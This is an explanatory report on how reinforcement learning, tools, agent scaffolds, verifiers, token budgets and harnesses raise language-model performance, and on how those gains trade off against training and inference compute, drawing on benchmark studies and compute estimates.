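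On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was about 9. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were paired with. A tenfold gain is no larger than many in the 2023 survey, but it applied to more kinds of task. Scores rose by more than five percentage points on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. Only about a tenth showed essentially no improvement, including a test of creative writing and one of guessing where a photograph was taken. However, benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and the training works best on tasks of that kind.

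Some of the gain comes from longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, and Epoch AI used this to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally, so a total CEG of 10 would be the product of roughly 3 from each. This split still overstates the effect of training, because even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. Turning it on made the answers another 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that harder tasks often need more steps, and reinforcement learning doesn't seem to let a model complete those steps in less text, so users keep paying for part of the improvement each time they use the model.

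The estimate also depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built on. Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its predecessor with reasoning training added, and thought OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The curve also doesn't account for differences in how efficiently earlier and later models used their pre-training compute. This could make the CEG too low, since better pre-training methods would have raised the ordinary models' scores too.

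Heavier reinforcement learning still brought large gains on software tasks in 2026. Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for its smaller one, Flash. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash from 48.7 to 65.7. Both improved fairly steadily as spending grew. After reinforcement learning, Flash scored higher than Pro had before it. If Xiaomi prepared both models in the same way, then by the direct comparison that Davidson and colleagues used, the CEG on this benchmark is at least the ratio of Pro's training compute to Flash's before reinforcement learning.

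### The rising cost

Before late 2024, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that reasoning training made it worthwhile to spend a larger share of the budget on post-training. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning training, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform as well overall. OpenAI could therefore make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding and search while using less compute in the final training run.

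OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning at a new scale requires many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and people have to build the problems and the programs that check the answers. OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic in coding, and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. This account is an inference from outside the company, which had not published either model's training compute, and it covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

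Post-training compute then grew much faster than pre-training compute. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1 had used four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. A tenfold increase costs little at first and a great deal later:

| Post-training as a share of pre-training | After a tenfold increase | Rise in total training compute |
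|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1× |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5× |

If post-training compute grew tenfold every four months, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that this growth rate could not last much more than a year, and that OpenAI's next major model would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of data or suitable problems might hold developers back.

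DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, scored close to o1 and was already well past the 1% mark. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The model generated about 2 trillion tokens during this training. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and the usual rule counts two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it. That comes to 8 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²³, in line with the estimate.

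Each of these operations also tends to cost more than one in pre-training, so their share of spending can be much larger than their share of FLOP. Text generation leaves much of a chip idle, so when Epoch AI estimates developers' spending, it assumes that reinforcement learning achieves only 5–20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. Xiaomi's accounts for MiMo-V2.6-Pro fit this. Generating attempts should take about a third as many operations as training on them, but the two cost almost the same, at 43.8% and 43.5% of the total. The remaining 12.7% went on grading the attempts.

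In at least one case, post-training may have used more compute than pre-training. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), from the marketing blog Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. When post-training uses this much compute, the net gain is the CEG divided by total compute, measured as a multiple of pre-training compute. With a CEG of 10, post-training that adds 1% to the compute gives a net gain of about 9.9, while post-training that adds 100% gives a net gain of 5. If it adds 1,000%, the developer has used 11 times the compute for a tenfold gain, which is slightly worse than pre-training for longer.

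Researchers have begun to study how best to split compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so far only in small models and in theory. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models at different points in pre-training to find the best result at each total compute budget. When the budget was small, almost all of it was best used for pre-training, because reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak starting model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The theoretical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pre-training the largest share, but its best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and later falls. Neither result establishes the right proportion for a frontier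 model.

Total compute also doesn't show how developers use it. A larger model uses more compute per attempt, so a fixed compute budget allows fewer attempts and fewer updates. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) therefore calls for researchers to report separately the compute they used to generate attempts, update the weights and score the answers.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

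Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. It may teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may only make the model do reliably what it could already do now and then. The usual test compares models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

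In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a success:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each one 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. After training, the model solves one problem 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 40%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%. The average user sees a large improvement, although the model can now solve fewer problems.

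In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of a set of undergraduate science problems than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues also tracked one 7-billion-parameter model's scores during training, using olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, which they split into training and test sets, and the easier MATH500 set.

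| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. Pass@256 hardly changed during those steps and fell clearly only later. Five other training algorithms gave similar results at 150 steps, and three of them finished with pass@256 very slightly above the base model's 69.1%.

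The base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model 19, all of which the base model could also solve. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, only one of which the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They checked only two problems, and found that the solutions resembled those the base model was most likely to write.

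Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this test in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions. The base model had answered seven, and of the six they could judge, five had at least one solution with valid reasoning, compared with four out of six for the trained model. Validity is also hard to judge. In one of the two sample solutions that the paper prints as correct, the model uses a sound method but adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and reaches the right answer because the errors cancel. The programming results are more reliable, since a model can't realistically pass a set of software tests by guessing.

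Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. They conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one, while current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do. They leave open whether much longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of feedback would take reinforcement learning past that limit.

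Several replies accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row as training progressed. A noticeable fraction became solvable, among new problems as well as those used in training, but the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains in the total. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. Part of the first result could be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and then has a 40% chance of solving it in the next 256 attempts without any training. The second result is harder to attribute to chance because it compares scores on whole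 benchmarks.

The table above is also consistent with overtraining. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test problems. The model was increasingly learning the particular problems it trained on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a modified method that preserves the model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only rarely, and most of the method's benefit comes from preserving that ability. So the fall in pass@k is at least partly a side effect of how developers train the model, and is weak evidence about whether the model has also learned something new.

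*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that greater reliability can produce new ability. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, it solves the whole problem with probability qⁿ. With 40 steps at 80% each, that is about 0.013%, and even with 256 attempts the model would succeed only 3% of the time. If training on shorter problems raises q to 98%, the model solves the 40-step problem 45% of the time in a single attempt. The pass@k test would then count the problem as newly within reach, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

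### Skills and their combination

In the other line of reply, researchers look for new combinations of old skills. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions, f and g, separately and never showed them f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the two, and the ability carried over to new settings. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on small puzzles learned to solve larger ones and ones whose solutions had structures unseen in training, though some lopsided structures stayed difficult.

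Other experiments found limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but the gain was usually only around 6 points on problems that combined two skills the model had practised separately. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) directly conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples, but achieved nothing without them, even though the model had every separate skill.

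Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these results describe models in different starting states. One condition is whether the model has the component skills. The other is whether it ever produces a complete solution within the number of attempts that training allows. Qu tested this on strings of five digits with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any ten, so that applying them in turn to 52817 gives 28175 and then 58175. Each problem required two to four operations and included both kinds. Qu fine-tuned small models on the separate operations, gave some of them a number of combined examples as well, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all. The results for two models were:

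| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Model | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operations only | Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Separate operations only | Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| With 100 combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| With 100 combined examples | Gemma-3-1B | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
| With 300 combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
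| With 300 combined examples | Gemma-3-1B | 96% → 99% | 99% → 100% |

Before seeing any combined examples, both models carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own. Qwen never combined the operations, so it earned no reward and did not improve. Gemma did no better on the test problems, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough for it to start improving. In the middle rows, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 a great deal, which one would not expect from Yue and colleagues' conclusion. For Qwen with 300 examples, most of the gain was at one attempt, as they would expect.

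This explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues studied models that could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, so training could make few more problems solvable at large k. *Select and Improve* and *OMEGA* probably include cases where the model never reached a reward. The evidence for Qu's account comes from toy tasks and models with fewer than two billion parameters. Qu acknowledges that it is also stronger for complete solutions than for component skills. Models that had seen the second operation only inside combined examples failed almost every test of that operation alone, yet still improved under reinforcement learning.

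*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that about two-thirds of the mathematics and coding studies it reviewed mainly emphasised gains at one attempt (pass@1), and about a third reported solving more problems when more attempts were allowed (larger k). This count doesn't settle the matter either, because a study that emphasises pass@1 doesn't rule out other improvements.

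### How far a fixed base model can improve

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, the base model's pass@k at a large k is the upper limit on the trained model's accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model in Yue and colleagues' study rose from 10% to 28% on the Omni-MATH test problems, still well below its limit of about 69%, and all six algorithms they compared left a gap of more than 40 points. On this view, the CEG depends on the number of attempts. It is high for someone who gets one answer, but about 1 or lower for someone who can make 256 attempts and check them all, because that person already had access to the ability before the training. The gain in reliability counts in full for tasks where answers can't be checked quickly or a failed attempt can't be repeated.

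If reinforcement learning can also combine skills, the base model's initial pass@k is not a fixed limit, because success on shorter problems brings longer ones within reach. Progress is then limited by missing skills and by gaps between one level of difficulty and the next. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. If that is right, a single base model can support several generations of improvement. It would not show which explanation is correct, since the same progress could occur if the base model set a fixed but high limit and training moved towards it.

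Developers can also change the model before reinforcement learning begins. In Qu's experiment, training on 300 examples raised Qwen's success rate from zero to 75% before any reinforcement learning. On a larger scale, developers add carefully chosen material between pre-training and post-training. Qu proposes judging this stage by how well it prepares the model for reinforcement learning rather than by the model's immediate scores. A failed attempt to train an ability into a model is therefore weak evidence that the model can't acquire it, because the attempt may have lacked only a small amount of the right data or a stronger teacher.

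The ceiling on gains from reinforcement learning also depends on the compute budget. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the 2 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-R1 generated in training amount to 200 million attempts, or 2,000 for each of 100,000 problems. If the model solved each problem only once in a million attempts, it would find a solution to about one problem in 500. With 100 times the compute, it would find a solution to about one in five, so there would be many more correct solutions to reward in training.

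## Gains from prompts, tools, scaffolds and longer inference

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters once, and every later answer benefits. Prompts, tools and scaffolds change the parameters little or not at all, but many of them increase the compute needed for each answer, which rises with the amount of text the model reads and writes.

The estimates that Davidson and colleagues made in 2023 are now history, since most come from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. They still show how differently the costs can fall:

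| Technique | CEG | One-time training, as a share of pre-training | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | above 9 on several tasks, 1.2 to 2 with later models | none | up to 10× |
| Toolformer (five tools) | 1 to above 20, depending on the task | 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT (a web browser) | above 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| LATS (an agent scaffold) | above 10 | none | about 80× |
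| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | above 26 | 0.05% | 200× |

### Chain-of-thought prompting

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer 17 × 24 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication within that amount. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can read both results back and only has to add them. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to work this way, usually by including a few solved problems with their working in the prompt. The working can be up to ten times as long as the answer, which explains the tenfold increase in inference compute.

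The technique helped most with arithmetic and with puzzles that follow a rule. On two sets of mathematical word problems, it improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did, which corresponds to a CEG of about 9. On a task of joining letters from several words, it helped more than a 67-fold increase in parameters, from 8 billion to 540 billion. Gains on other mathematics and common-sense benchmarks were smaller.

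The lower values in the table come from the second, newer set of models that Davidson and colleagues used. Step-by-step reasoning still raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than ten points on Aqua, the set of mathematics questions with the meaningless CEG of 0.05.

Writing out steps does little for a question that depends on remembering one fact. Reasoning models also write out their steps without a special prompt, so the prompt alone probably adds much less to a current model than it did to PaLM.

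### Tools

A tool supplies information that a model can't reliably produce from its parameters alone, such as exact arithmetic, recent facts or today's date. The model writes a request, a program carries it out and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues writing. The model may need a little fine-tuning to learn when and how to write these requests.

Toolformer taught a model with about 6 billion parameters to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Fine-tuning on about 260 million tokens took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10²² for pre-training. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. It also beat a model with 7 times as much training compute on question answering. It showed no significant gain on translation, even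 though it had a translator. GPT-3 comes from a different model family, so part of the difference may not be due to tools.

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that learned to answer questions with a web browser by imitating about 6,200 human demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues derived its CEG of 13 by observing that eight times as many demonstrations improved WebGPT more than increasing its size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. The figure measures the benefit of more demonstrations for a model that could already browse, not the benefit of adding a browser. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthful answers, they compare WebGPT with plain GPT-3 and get a CEG above 220, but there WebGPT also produced several answers and submitted the best.

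Gains from text retrieval vary just as much. In another experiment in the survey, researchers gave existing models a system that finds passages similar to the text they are predicting. Adding it took less than 3.3% of pre-training compute and increased inference compute by less than 10%. The CEG was 43 on one collection of text and between 8 and 17 on another, but there was almost no gain on two others.

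The table lists the extra inference compute for Toolformer and WebGPT as zero. Zero is too low for WebGPT, because the model has to process the web pages it opens as well as the question.

### Agent scaffolds

By default, a language model takes in one text and returns one text. That suits a single question but not a job that involves subtasks, trial and error, or remembering earlier steps. A scaffold handles such jobs by calling the model repeatedly. AutoGPT, a popular scaffold from 2023, had GPT-4 write a list of subtasks, rank them, store them and carry them out. Reflexion had the model write down what went wrong in one attempt, then added these notes to the prompt for the next. Voyager, a scaffold for the game Minecraft, saved working code in a library so that the model could reuse it in harder tasks.

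Other scaffolds search through possible solutions. Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several next steps, rate how promising each is, and continue from the best. In one test, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The search visited about 70 partial solutions and called the model about four times for each, or about 280 calls for one puzzle. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this takes more than 100 times as much compute as a single chain of thought.

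LATS combines a search of this kind with feedback from outside the model, such as the result of running the code it has written. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, LATS considered five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice per option, for up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. The CEG of 10 is the ratio between common guesses at the two models' training compute, because OpenAI had published neither figure. On a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold, and GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. The log-linear formula, using a line through only those two models' scores, therefore gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400.

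A scaffold can organise a model's steps, but the model must still be able to carry them out. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none created a Bitcoin wallet.

### Choosing among many answers

As the pass@k results showed, a model that rarely solves a problem in one attempt will often solve it in at least one of 100. The difficulty is picking out the correct answer. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to do this, using versions of GPT-3 and school word problems. The model wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, and a copy of it learned to predict which were correct. At about 200 tokens each, the solutions came to 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of pre-training. For each new problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and the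 verifier read them all, so an answer took 200 times as much compute as a single attempt.

With the verifier, a model of about 6 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter model. A single answer from the larger model takes about 26 times as much compute as one from the smaller model, but the smaller model with its verifier needed nearly 8 times as much inference compute as the larger one.

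Further attempts stop helping when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user takes any solution it accepts. If the model is right with probability p on each attempt, then accuracy with unlimited attempts is

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct (p = 5%), a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong solutions limits accuracy to 51%, and one that accepts 1% limits it to 84%. Accuracy can approach 100% only if the verifier accepts no wrong solutions. With majority voting, if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

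The research group METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, cites work by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. When no program could check the answers, though, the gains from majority voting and learned verifiers levelled off after several hundred attempts. In programming, where tests can check answers, DeepMind's AlphaCode was still improving at a million attempts.

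### Success and the token budget

Current agents can also use extra compute within a single long attempt, by running code, reading the error message and trying something else. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this helps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), which tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the text grew too long for the model to process at once, a summary replaced the older part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts it was told after each answer whether that answer was correct.

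The table shows the average gain compared with the budget evaluators usually allow. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
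| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores seem to gain little from a larger budget, but the budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the end. HealthBench scores hardly changed with 625 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

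These scores are also higher than an ordinary user would see. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model couldn't tell which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give the model that feedback.

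Computer security suits long attempts because the agent can see whether an attack has worked. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

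A larger token budget also lets a model complete longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and defines a model's horizon as the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

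This is partly because long tasks need many tokens. Across cyber and software tasks, even the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens needed thousands for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. No model completed a simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a token limit below 30 million. A low limit therefore rules out the longest tasks first, whatever the model's ability.

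The gain also depends on the model. One recent model's horizon grew from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range of budgets, while older models gained less. McFadyen and colleagues compared generations task by task and found that newer models mainly solved more tasks, especially hard ones, and did so more reliably. The newer models also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks compared. METR similarly says that new models can reach scores an earlier model would hardly have reached on any budget. A fixed multiplier for "ten times the tokens" would therefore overstate the gain for old models and understate it for new ones.

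Extra tokens are eventually wasted when an agent has made a fatal mistake or is following a hopeless idea. Irregular measures this with the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, because short attempts rarely succeed, then falls as the budget grows and finally rises again. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the steady gains may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

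### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

A test in September 2026 showed how much a scaffold can matter even when it adds no tools and no extra attempts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's model with two harnesses and six settings of reasoning effort, on games that are not public:

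| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

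The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one action to the next. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning behind Astra's earlier actions and condenses a long history so that the model can keep using it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the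 output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra is consistent with that result. Neither company's published scores separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from that of condensing the history.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. On the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster, because it did not have to keep recovering information it already had.

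This gap can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from these results, because they don't include a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute and tested with the Standard harness. Without one, the number of points added by a tenfold increase in training compute is unknown. At maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points, so the log-linear formula would give a CEG of about 3,900 if a tenfold increase added 10 points, 62 if it added 20, and 8 if it added 40. The higher score is also close to the maximum, where a curve flattens and the compute needed for the last few points could be almost any amount.

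The baseline is also a problem. A CEG compares an enhanced model with a plain one, but OpenAI says its models learn in training to use their earlier reasoning, which the Standard harness removes. At least part of the gap therefore comes from restoring an ability the model already had. A different model, trained to rely on written notes, might show a much smaller gap without being any more capable. Finally, the CEG does not count the saving in inference compute, which is one of the main benefits here.

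The Standard harness tests models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison misleadingly set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

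ARC Prize also tested Astra with a more elaborate harness that let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with the results of its human players, who had no such help.

### The exchange between training and inference

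If longer inference can replace some training, developers can reach the same performance either with a smaller model that works longer or with a larger one that answers quickly. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated the rate of exchange from several techniques. Each row of this table keeps performance constant:

| Type of task | Training compute saved | Increase in inference compute |
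|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | about 10× | 10× to 100× |
| Tasks that need a chain of reasoning or split into easier parts | about 100× | 100× to 1,000× |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 1,000× to 10,000× | 100,000× to 1,000,000× |

They had seen exchanges as large as those in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics. The verifier for school mathematics did better than these rates, cutting training compute by a factor of 26 for about 8 times the inference compute. Such comparisons depend on the technique and on how well developers trained the larger model.

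Inference compute can replace training compute only within limits. Villalobos and Atkinson illustrate this with programs that play the board game Hex and search ahead before each move. For weak players, 1.6 orders of magnitude (about 40 times) more search could replace 1 order of magnitude of training. For strong players, only 1.1 orders of magnitude more search could replace 1.6 of training. Close to perfect play, neither could replace the other, because the program needed both a large model and a long search. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise puts the useful range at a few orders of magnitude at most, after which each further reduction in one kind of compute requires a larger and larger increase in the other.

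Later estimates give similar rates, though they are not all independent. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times the inference compute has about the same effect as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, but it relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), Ruiloba Portilla compared published results for many models and concluded that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). The paper's example is a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The best models in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens to reach that score, and those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, which is only about 14 times as many (1.2 orders of magnitude).

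The compute needed per token also depends on the model's size. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters, so each token takes about a third as much compute. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the operations. Actual models don't follow the rule closely, and the ones in the comparison also differ in age and training methods, so this correction is rough as well.

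No single rate holds for every task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which had 9 times the training compute. The larger model scored higher at every level of inference. Additional tokens helped it about five times as much as the smaller model on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but helped the smaller model more on tau2-bench. The larger model generally gained more per token on the harder benchmarks and the smaller model on the easier ones, though two models are little evidence for a general rule.

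### One answer or a billion

Whether a gain is cheap depends on how many people are going to use it. Over a model's lifetime,

total compute = training compute + number of answers × inference compute per answer

A developer trains a model once but uses compute for inference on every answer. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that generating one token takes about the square root of the model's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per token, or 3 × 10¹⁶ for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A technique that multiplies inference compute by 100 still uses less than a millionth of the training compute per answer, so a researcher can easily demonstrate it. But inference would match the training compute after about 3 million such answers, instead of 300 million ordinary ones.

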